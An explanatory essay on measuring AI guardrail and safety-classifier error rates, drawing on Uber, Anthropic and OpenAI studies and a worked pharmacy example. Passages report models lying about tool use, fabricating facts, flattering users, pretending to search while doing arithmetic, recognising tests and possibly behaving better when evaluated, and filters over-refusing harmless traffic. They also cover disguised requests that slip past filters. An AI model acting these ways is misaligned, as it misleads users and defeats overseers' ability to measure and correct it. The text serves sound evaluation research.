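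The items also have to be typical of their kind. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that Uber uses to keep its customer-facing agents to their intended tasks. While choosing a model for it, they tested several candidates on three sets of legitimate requests to one of the company's agents. The smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, wrongly blocked 51% of the most frequent requests, 33% of a random sample and 47% of a more extensive set. A tester could reasonably label all three sets "harmless requests to this agent", yet their false-alarm rates differ by up to 18 points. Weighting cannot correct for that, because it changes how much each kind of request counts but not the error rate measured within each kind.

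Finally, the battery has to include every kind of message that customers send. Suppose 5,000 of the pharmacy's ordinary messages are in Welsh, the filter blocks a fifth of them, and every item in the battery is in English. The filter would then make about 990 more errors a month than the tester calculated. The true total would be 0.41% instead of 0.31%, and the reweighted score would not reflect the difference. Kaur treats the match between test inputs and actual use as a separate requirement from sample size.

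The three conditions are easier to meet for harmless messages, which the pharmacy can sample directly from its traffic. For disguised requests, the tester will usually have to rely on written items and guess what share of traffic such requests make up. A range is a more honest way to report that part of the estimate. With 3 to 560 disguised requests a month and a 40% error rate, the pharmacy would expect to miss between about 1 and 224 of them.

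### Why 100 ordinary items are too few

Even if the pharmacy knew every share exactly, its battery couldn't give a usable total. The standard error of an error rate measured on n independent items is

√(f(1 − f) / n).

For 100 ordinary items with a true error rate of 0.2%, the standard error is √(0.002 × 0.998 / 100), or about 0.45 percentage points. Ordinary messages make up 98.9% of traffic, so they contribute a standard error of about 0.44 points to the total error rate, which is only 0.31%.

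If the other three rates are exactly right, no possible result from 100 ordinary items would bring the tester's total close to the true error rate. There is an 82% chance that the guardrails block none of these items, in which case the tester would put the error rate for ordinary messages at zero and the total at 0.11%. There is a 16% chance that they block exactly one, which would put the total at 1.10%.

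A quarter of the battery consists of disguised items, far more than the tester needs to estimate the total error rate. Their measured error rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, but disguised requests are such a small part of traffic that this adds only 0.0005 points of uncertainty to the total.

Statisticians' standard rule for getting the most precise total from a sample is to make the number of items of each kind proportional to p<sub>k</sub> √(f<sub>k</sub>(1 − f<sub>k</sub>)). For a battery of 400 items, that would mean 373 ordinary messages, 25 sensitive ones, 2 plain disallowed requests and no disguised ones. The battery would be useless for finding out how the filter fails, and its standard error would still be about 0.24 points.

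Separate tests would work better. The pharmacy could keep its 200 harmful items and run 20,000 ordinary messages and 1,000 sensitive ones from its own records through the guardrails. This would reduce the standard error to about 0.03 points, a tenth of the total. Once someone had sorted the messages, staff would need to review only the blocked ones, about 40 ordinary and 100 sensitive.

### When a different mix changes the ranking

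Suppose a vendor offers the pharmacy a second set of guardrails that is stricter with disguised requests:

| | Current guardrails | Stricter guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ordinary | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Error rate, sensitive | 10% | 12% |
| Error rate, plainly disallowed | 5% | 4% |
| Error rate, disguised | 40% | 10% |
| Battery's error rate | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Error rate in traffic | 0.31% | 0.62% |

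The stricter guardrails make half as many errors in the battery but twice as many in traffic. They would prevent 39 more misses a month and cause 3,167 more false alarms, or about 81 for each miss prevented. The pharmacy might still prefer them if it thinks a disallowed reply is more than 81 times as bad as a wrongly blocked question, a judgment it can't make from the error rates alone.

The difference between two sets of guardrails, A and B, is

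Σ p<sub>k</sub> (f<sub>k,A</sub> − f<sub>k,B</sub>).

If guardrail A does at least as well as guardrail B on every kind of message, B can't have a lower overall error rate, whatever mix of those kinds users send. If A is better on some kinds and worse on others, the ranking depends on the mix. A tester can therefore check whether a ranking holds for every mix by comparing the error rates on each kind of message, without knowing how common each kind is among users.

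Uber's results contain examples of both. Pal and colleagues tested several versions of their filter on PAGE, a battery they built from conversations with four imagined assistants for office work, messaging, banking and travel. About half of its messages should be blocked, either as attacks or because they are outside the assistant's job. One version of the filter used an allowlist, a written list of what the assistant may do. Another added a blocklist of forbidden requests to an allowlist:

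| Version | Accuracy on PAGE | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| Revised allowlist | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |

Adding the blocklist appears to improve on the first allowlist. But if h is the share of messages that the filter should block, the two versions make equally many errors when

9.9h + 3.7(1 − h) = 2.0h + 8.2(1 − h),

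which gives h ≈ 36%. Below that share, the first allowlist makes fewer errors. If 5% of messages should be blocked, its error rate is 4.0%, compared with 7.9% for the version with a blocklist. Few companies would expect a third of their customers' messages to deserve blocking, so the order on PAGE is probably the wrong way round for actual use.

The revised allowlist has lower rates of both types of error than the first, so it should rank higher whatever share of messages is harmless. However, its advantage on harmless messages is only 0.1 percentage points, or about one message out of 1,004. If that difference is due to chance and the first allowlist is actually slightly better on harmless messages, the first could have the lower overall error rate in traffic where almost everything is harmless. In most products, errors on harmless messages have by far the largest weight in the overall rate,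 so even a small difference there can change the ranking.

Uber's choice of model involved a similar trade-off. The model it deployed wrongly blocked 1% of randomly sampled legitimate requests and approved 15% of attacks. Another model blocked 4% and approved 7%. If legitimate requests and attacks were equally common, the other model would have the lower error rate, 5.5% against 8%. The deployed model has the lower error rate if attacks are less than about 27% of messages. It was also faster, with a median response time of 95 milliseconds instead of 150.

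Pal and colleagues require each new version of the filter to meet set standards separately on clear-cut examples, on attacks and borderline cases, and on messages sampled from live traffic. They don't rely on a single average because a gain on one set could hide a loss on another.

### The older debate in software testing

Software engineers argued about the same two uses of a test long before chatbots existed. They use some tests to make a program fail so that they can fix it, and others to estimate how reliably it will work for its users. The second use requires inputs that resemble real use. Engineers call the expected frequency of each input the operational profile, which Musa described in a 1993 article. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) cites that article for the warning that even a crude profile takes considerable effort to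 produce.

Their formula for a program's failure probability is the second sum in the pharmacy example, except that each possible input is treated as its own kind, with an error rate of either 0 or 1. The failure probability is the total share of use that falls on inputs with an error rate of 1.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990) argued in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that the two aims call for different inputs. They examined the common practice of dividing a program's inputs into classes and testing a few from each, as a prompt battery does. Suppose there are 100 classes, all equally common in use, and the program fails on every input in one of them. One test per class will certainly find the failure, while 100 inputs drawn at random from actual use would find it only about 63% of the time. In their simplest model, this was about the most that dividing the inputs could help. In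 many less tidy simulations, random testing was at least 80% as effective as testing by class.

That result depends on the classes being about equally common, so it is weaker evidence against batteries than it seems. At the pharmacy, only one message in 10,000 is a disguised request, so a battery finds missed ones far sooner than a random sample does. Hamlet and Taylor likewise concluded that dividing the inputs into classes helps when testers have good reason to suspect particular classes and test them more heavily. They also considered it the only way to look for rare, catastrophic failures, which might otherwise first appear in use.

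They were much more sceptical of what engineers conclude when such tests find nothing. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful runs on typical inputs. One successful test in each of 100 classes of input supports only a failure rate below about 1 in 25, even if the tests were as good as random ones. Choosing the classes cleverly doesn't close this gap. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Anthropic has taken a similar view of red teaming, describing it as a qualitative approach that can precede automated, quantitative tests.

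Frankl and colleagues also asked which kind of testing leaves the more reliable program once engineers have repaired the defects it finds. In one of their examples, a program fails on 1.5% of real uses. One defect causes failures in 1% of uses, and five smaller ones each cause failures in 0.1%. The engineers have six tests with which to reduce the failure rate to 1% or less, which requires finding and repairing either the large defect or all five small ones.

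Six inputs drawn from real use reach the target 5.8% of the time, almost always by triggering the large defect. If a tester instead aims one test at each defect, with a 50% chance of triggering each small one and a 1% chance of triggering the large one, the tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time but reaches the target only 4.1% of the time. Success depends heavily on how good the tester's guesses are. With a 70% chance of triggering each small defect, the tester reaches the target 17.6% of the time, and a tester certain to trigger every small defect always reaches it. Even at 50%, the tester does better than random testing on average, leaving a failure rate of 1.24% compared with 1.44%, so the choice between these two methods depends on whether the engineers care more about the average failure rate or about reaching the target.

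The pharmacy example shows why a guardrail battery shouldn't be judged by the number of failures it finds. Eliminating every disguised miss would reduce the errors customers experience by 1.3%, while halving the false alarms on ordinary questions would reduce them by 32%. But Frankl and colleagues measured a failure's importance only by how often it occurs and set its consequences aside. The pharmacy can't ignore consequences, because the 40 disguised misses in a month could do more damage than the 1,978 blocked questions about deliveries and repeat prescriptions.

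The models in this debate also assume that a program always gives the same result for the same input, that every repair works without causing new failures, and that the tester notices every failure. None of these assumptions holds for guardrail tests, because replies vary between runs, lowering the threshold adds false alarms, and graders make mistakes.

Attackers make the error rate harder to estimate because they look for inputs on which the system fails. If they learn which disguises work, those disguises will become more common in traffic, and an estimate based on last month's operational profile will understate this month's misses. The software studies give good reason to keep fault-finding and estimation separate, but they don't show how the pharmacy should divide its testing budget between them.

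### False alarms measured on live traffic

False alarms are the easiest errors to measure without a battery, because a random sample of traffic already reflects the mix of messages users send. A company can run a filter on real messages and count how many it flags. It can do this before launch through a shadow deployment, in which the filter classifies live messages but doesn't block any.

Anthropic has published such figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first built a prototype against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with thresholds that strongly favoured security. It refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. They then improved the method and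 trained new filters on rules about chemical weapons only. The effect of these filters varied widely with the messages:

| Messages | Blocked by the filters |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals than without the filters |
| 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, besides the 3.6% that the model refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 1.50% |
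| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions | 26.05% |

The highest rate is almost 70 times the lowest. Someone who tested the filters only on GPQA would find them intolerable, while the live figure alone might not show how badly they would serve a chemistry department. Both figures can be right because few people on claude.ai ask questions like GPQA's. Even if every extra refusal came from such questions, they could make up at most about 1.5% of conversations (0.38 / 26.05).

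The 0.38-point increase in live traffic amounts to only 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The rate also depends on how much the rules forbid. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to rules that also covered the other types of weapon, the false-alarm rate on claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

Anthropic's next generation of filters allows a more direct comparison between a public dataset and live use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. A third system, which refused 0.036% of live queries, used two filters in sequence, with the second set to flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own. The WildChat rates were therefore of the right order of magnitude,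 but 1.4 to 2.8 times the live refusal rates.

Part of the difference between the first two systems may come from their users, because one protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other Claude Opus 4, and people may use the two models for different things. Filters with the same flag rate on one dataset can also differ on another. When Cunningham and colleagues set several filters to a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, one that read the model's activations flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others.

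The final system ran in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 and would have refused 0.05% of queries. Its low-compute first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, so a tester who counted every first-stage flag as a refusal would have overestimated the refusal rate by a factor of about 110. A sample of 5,000 queries would have contained only two or three refusals, too few to estimate the rate reliably, which is a good reason to run a shadow deployment for a month.

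Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The rate probably did fall, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the earlier one comes from a sample of conversations and the later one from individual queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a conversation with ten queries would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal. The two systems also enforced different rules.

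Uber's production figures are lower than its test results too. On PAGE, the revised allowlist wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and wrongly approved 4.7% of those it should have blocked. In production, Pal and colleagues report rates below 1% and below 2% across various agents. A likely reason is that the test and production messages differ within each group. PAGE deliberately includes 288 requests that would be fine for one assistant but not for the one that received them, and its four assistants aren't Uber's own. A different ratio of harmful to harmless messages can't explain the lower rates, since each rate is calculated within only one of the two groups.

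Even when a filter's error rates are low, many of its blocks can be mistakes. If 1% of messages to an Uber agent should be blocked and the filter's error rates are at the reported limits, about half of its blocks would be wrong. The definition of a mistake can matter just as much. Some PAGE messages combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the filter blocked 92.2% of these. The false-alarm rate was 3.6% when Pal and colleagues counted those blocks as correct and 17.1% when they counted them as errors.

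A block rate is also different from a false-alarm rate, because some blocks are correct, but it does set an upper limit on false alarms. The pharmacy's guardrails block 0.39% of all messages, so at most 0.39% of messages can be false alarms, and the actual figure is 0.30%. Anthropic's live refusal rates can also be read as upper limits, which would be close to the actual false-alarm rates if few users ask about weapons. Pal and colleagues warn that block rates aren't error rates until someone has labelled a sample of the messages.

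Misses are much harder to measure this way, because they are among the messages that the guardrails let through. The pharmacy's guardrails pass 996,107 messages a month, of which 85 are misses, so a person reading them at random would find one in about every 11,700. Uber reduces the work by having a stronger model classify sampled messages without access to the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and some of those where they agree. This works well for requests that the stronger model recognises, but if both the model and the filter miss a disguised request, reviewers would find it only if it was in their sample of agreements.

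## Using real conversations to forecast failures

A developer that keeps its users' conversations can test a new model on them instead of on invented prompts. It can pick conversations that earlier models handled badly to make the test hard, or draw them at random to forecast how often the new model will fail in use.

### Conversations that earlier models got wrong

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), recent models were close to perfect on the company's standard set of disallowed requests, so the scores no longer showed small improvements. OpenAI replaced that set with Production Benchmarks, which uses longer conversations that resemble real ones. It built these tests around cases its existing models had not yet handled well, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns there that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic",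 and it repeats the warning for GPT-6 Astra.

Hard test conversations overstate failure rates by such different amounts across categories that no single correction would work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues that OpenAI released in June 2026, reports both test results and rates in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed replies in 16.9% of the hard conversations about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In traffic, the rates were 13.7 and 110.2 per 100,000 replies, respectively. The test rate was therefore about 1,200 times the real one for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, and the test wrongly showed violence as the more frequent failure.

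Such a set is still an efficient way to collect failures. GPT-5.4 failed in 21% of the hard harassment conversations, so 100 of them would give engineers about 21 failures to study. At the traffic rate of 63.4 failures per 100,000 replies, they would have to grade about 33,000 replies to find as many. Engineers can also rerun the set on each new version to check whether old mistakes have come back.

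Testing a new model only on the old model's failures can make the new one look safer than it is. Suppose the pharmacy's current assistant and a new one each mishandle 1% of messages, but only 30% of the messages that one mishandles are also mishandled by the other. On 100 messages that the current assistant got wrong, the new one would fail only 30, so it would look far safer even though both have the same overall error rate. The tester could avoid this by also collecting the new assistant's failures from an equally large sample, then running both assistants on both sets of failures.

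A chosen set of prompts can sometimes give a roughly accurate estimate of how much a model's behaviour will change with real users. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke it. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, 64% lower than its predecessor, GPT-4o, which scored 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. However, this comparison covers only one behaviour, which OpenAI had specifically trained the model to reduce.

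### How a simulated deployment works

To forecast rates directly, Williams and colleagues regenerate the next reply in a random sample of past conversations. The procedure has five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close to the real product as possible.
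3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the model that grades the replies. The share of replies that fail in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader scores replies from real traffic. The team then checks whether its list missed anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the forecasts were.

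The method tests a single reply because the original user isn't there to react to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking models. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, any conversation with an attached file, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex. The pharmacy reaches its model through the API, so the published rates don't cover customers like its own.

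The 20 categories include disallowed content, such as harassment and help with violent crime, and misleading behaviour, such as lying about tool use. None covers refusals of harmless requests, so the study provides evidence about misses but not false alarms, although the same procedure could forecast both.

For a business as small as the pharmacy, false alarms would be much easier to forecast than misses. Suppose it replays 50,000 of last month's messages through new guardrails with the same error rates as the current ones. It would expect about 149 false alarms but only about 4 misses. If it saw 4 misses, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10, so the pharmacy might not notice if the miss rate doubled.

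### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulations were good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's hard conversations. Three of the hard conversations' six errors were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and there was therefore no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulations' lead narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

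The ties also show how a hard set can miss a problem. In traffic, GPT-5.4 produced extremist content more than five times as often as GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, but neither model failed on any prompt in the hard set.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to useless:

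| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in traffic | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. Someone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled.

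Williams and colleagues had also predicted that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This pattern is encouraging because large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. A large forecast change isn't a reliable sign of a real one either, as calculator hacking shows.

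To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Since the model and the users were the same, any difference from the rate in real traffic had to come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the live product's, which it has since fixed. If that was the cause, later forecasts should be better, but this study can't show that.

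The team registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which were blind but not made before the release. The March forecasts had a better average score than the hard conversations, but a lead that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. In the final comparison, that chance was just under 5%, but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation because the comparison includes a correction made after the team had seen the results.

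These comparisons also test only how well the simulation predicts the grader's counts. A grader that missed half of all harassment would miss it in both the simulation and the real traffic, so the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while both were half the true rate.

The audit for new problems has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it in a simulation run before that model's release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in the period. It was also fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer problems.

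### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get too favourable a score. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and classify each as real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it usually recognised the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

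Some of the evaluations in this comparison tested for cheating on tasks or for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. The others measured skill in mathematics, programming and answering questions. None was a guardrail battery, so we can't assume that models recognise 99% of battery items as tests. AdvBench's openly criminal commands might be just as easy to recognise, but a one-line question about sleeping tablets contains few clues that it is a test.

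A model that recognises a test when asked also may not notice one unprompted or act on it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to an evaluation of its alignment in 26.8% of the scheming runs, 1.2% of the cheating runs and none of the skill tests. In production, the share was 0.018%.

The main worry with a battery is that the model refuses a disallowed request because it looks like a test, but would answer a customer who asked for the same thing. The opposite error is also possible. OpenAI notes in its card for GPT-6 Astra that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

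The pharmacy could check its battery by mixing 200 of its test prompts with 200 customer messages and asking a model which ones are tests. If the model labels 90% of the test prompts as tests, but only 5% of the customer messages, the tester should rewrite the obvious prompts in the customers' style. The tester could then run both versions and compare each original with its rewrite to see whether the artificial style had affected the refusals.

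Agent runs are harder to simulate convincingly. An unreleased model can't safely change live systems, so OpenAI has another model make up the responses of the agent's tools. To test the simulations, a judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and picked which was real. With a perfect imitation, it would pick the simulated run 50% of the time. In an early version, it did so only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% after the team gave the tool simulator a copy of the original code, records of past tool responses and other aids.

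For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 42.6%. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra's runs received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for Sol. The difference was about 57% on tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, so the awareness expressed in Astra's reasoning doesn't explain its lower rate, although unexpressed awareness still could.

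### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace it. They used each of three models to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in production. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

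Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. They singled out six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. WildChat's conversations are from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

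Outside testers also can't read the private reasoning of most commercial models, and that reasoning helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misleading behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Researchers can use public conversations to run the same test on models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke dangerous behaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models in both sets of results, the rank correlation was 0.973,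 where 1 means identical order. The two tests ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

The agreement is surprising because WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both tests measure general quality without isolating the dangerous behaviour.

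I find the more cautious explanation easier to believe, because newer models tend to do better on both tests, and any two measures that improve over time will rank models similarly.

 

A better test would compare WildChat's ranking with Petri's results on high-stakes behaviour alone. The judge may also favour other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

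### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one.

Testers are more likely to find disallowed replies if they sample suspicious conversations more heavily, then reweight the results to correct for this, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of the pharmacy's million monthly messages as suspicious. Staff grade the replies to 2,000 of these and to 2,000 of the other 990,000. They find 16 disallowed replies in the suspicious group and none in the other. Because staff graded one in five suspicious messages, the estimate is 80 disallowed replies a month. At that rate, a random sample of 4,000 messages would have contained 0.32 disallowed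 replies on average.

The estimate is weakest for the large group of messages that the classifier rated harmless. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 2,000 of these messages is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.15%, or almost 1,500 disallowed replies a month. Oversampling therefore gives a precise count of the failures that the classifier can detect, but little information about the others.

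The same idea works on replies to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful replies more readily. They sample k replies from the altered model and estimate the original model's chance of a harmful reply as

(1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the original and altered models' chances of producing reply x. Suppose the altered model produces a certain harmful reply one time in five and the original produces it one time in 10,000. Each occurrence then counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If it appears 100 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000, as it should be. Ordinary sampling would probably find nothing in 500 tries.

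On the team's benchmarks, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's internals, so the pharmacy couldn't use it through an API. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a prompt could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of how often the model will give harmful replies when thousands of customers phrase the request their own way.

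Jones and colleagues forecast beyond the prompts tested by extending the trend in the highest failure chances. Suppose one question in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The negative logarithms of these chances are 6.91 and 4.61, so the value shrinks by a third when the number of questions grows tenfold. If the trend continues, the value will be 3.07 for one question in 10,000 and 2.05 for one in 100,000, which correspond to chances of 4.6% and 12.9%.

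Jones and colleagues checked the method on sets up to about a thousand times as large as the test, but popular products receive billions of messages, and the trend may not continue that far. They also did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a population of users will obtain a violation, given the share who are attackers. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a one-in-100,000 chance can be split into five successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Each step samples only cases that passed the previous one. They calculate that this takes about 100,000 samples instead of 10 million.

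When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The tester has to assume the share of attackers. From its sample of 10,000 messages, the pharmacy could estimate only that there were between 3 and 560 disguised requests per million messages, so it could calculate a result for each assumed share but wouldn't know which one applied.

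### When the traffic changes

Past conversations can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. If a pharmacy starts letting its assistant reorder prescriptions, last month's messages will contain no attempts to reorder someone else's prescription. The tester has to write test prompts for this before launch and can sample real attempts only afterwards.

Old conversations also contain tactics shaped by the previous model's responses. An attacker whose cover story failed against that model may have given up or tried another trick, and the simulation replays the same messages. A real attacker would respond to the new model's refusals. A forecast of disguised requests is therefore likely to be too low if attackers find a method that works and share it.

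Failure rates drift even without a new feature or trick. Williams and colleagues found that in a typical category, the failure rate varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which they did not do in their main study.

A company can watch for such changes by monitoring its filter's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from an earlier period. At each score, the monitor compares the share of messages in each set that scored at or below it, and it raises an alarm if the largest gap is too big. If 95% of the earlier messages scored below 0.5 and only 70% of recent ones do,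 the largest gap is at least 25 percentage points.

The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts that Leong constructed, after about 40 messages on average with the shorter window. But these shifts were drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If disguised requests to the pharmacy rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 a month, the extra 900 would make up less than 0.1% of its messages, and a window of 100 messages would usually contain none of them. The filter also gives many disguised requests the same low scores as ordinary questions, so the monitor might miss the increase even with a much larger window.

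The monitor also raises false alarms, which became 5.4 times as common when Leong ran it on varied production traffic without recalibrating it. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, which could mean a new attack or a seasonal rise in questions about hay fever tablets. Someone still has to read a sample of the messages to find the cause.

### Access to private conversations

Only the company that holds the conversations can run the most accurate kind of simulation. OpenAI removes identifying information before using the conversations and publishes only totals, so outsiders can't regrade the replies or check the sample. To protect users, the study also excludes Temporary Chats and conversations from people who withhold permission for the use of their data. This may bias the results, because people who want something disallowed may be more likely to choose either option.

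Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers compare public collections of conversations, gathered with users' consent, against their private traffic and publish the size of the errors. Outside testers would then know how far to trust forecasts from those collections. The pharmacy already has its customers' messages, but many concern health. Before it replays them through a new supplier's model, it should remove names and addresses and check what its customers have agreed to.
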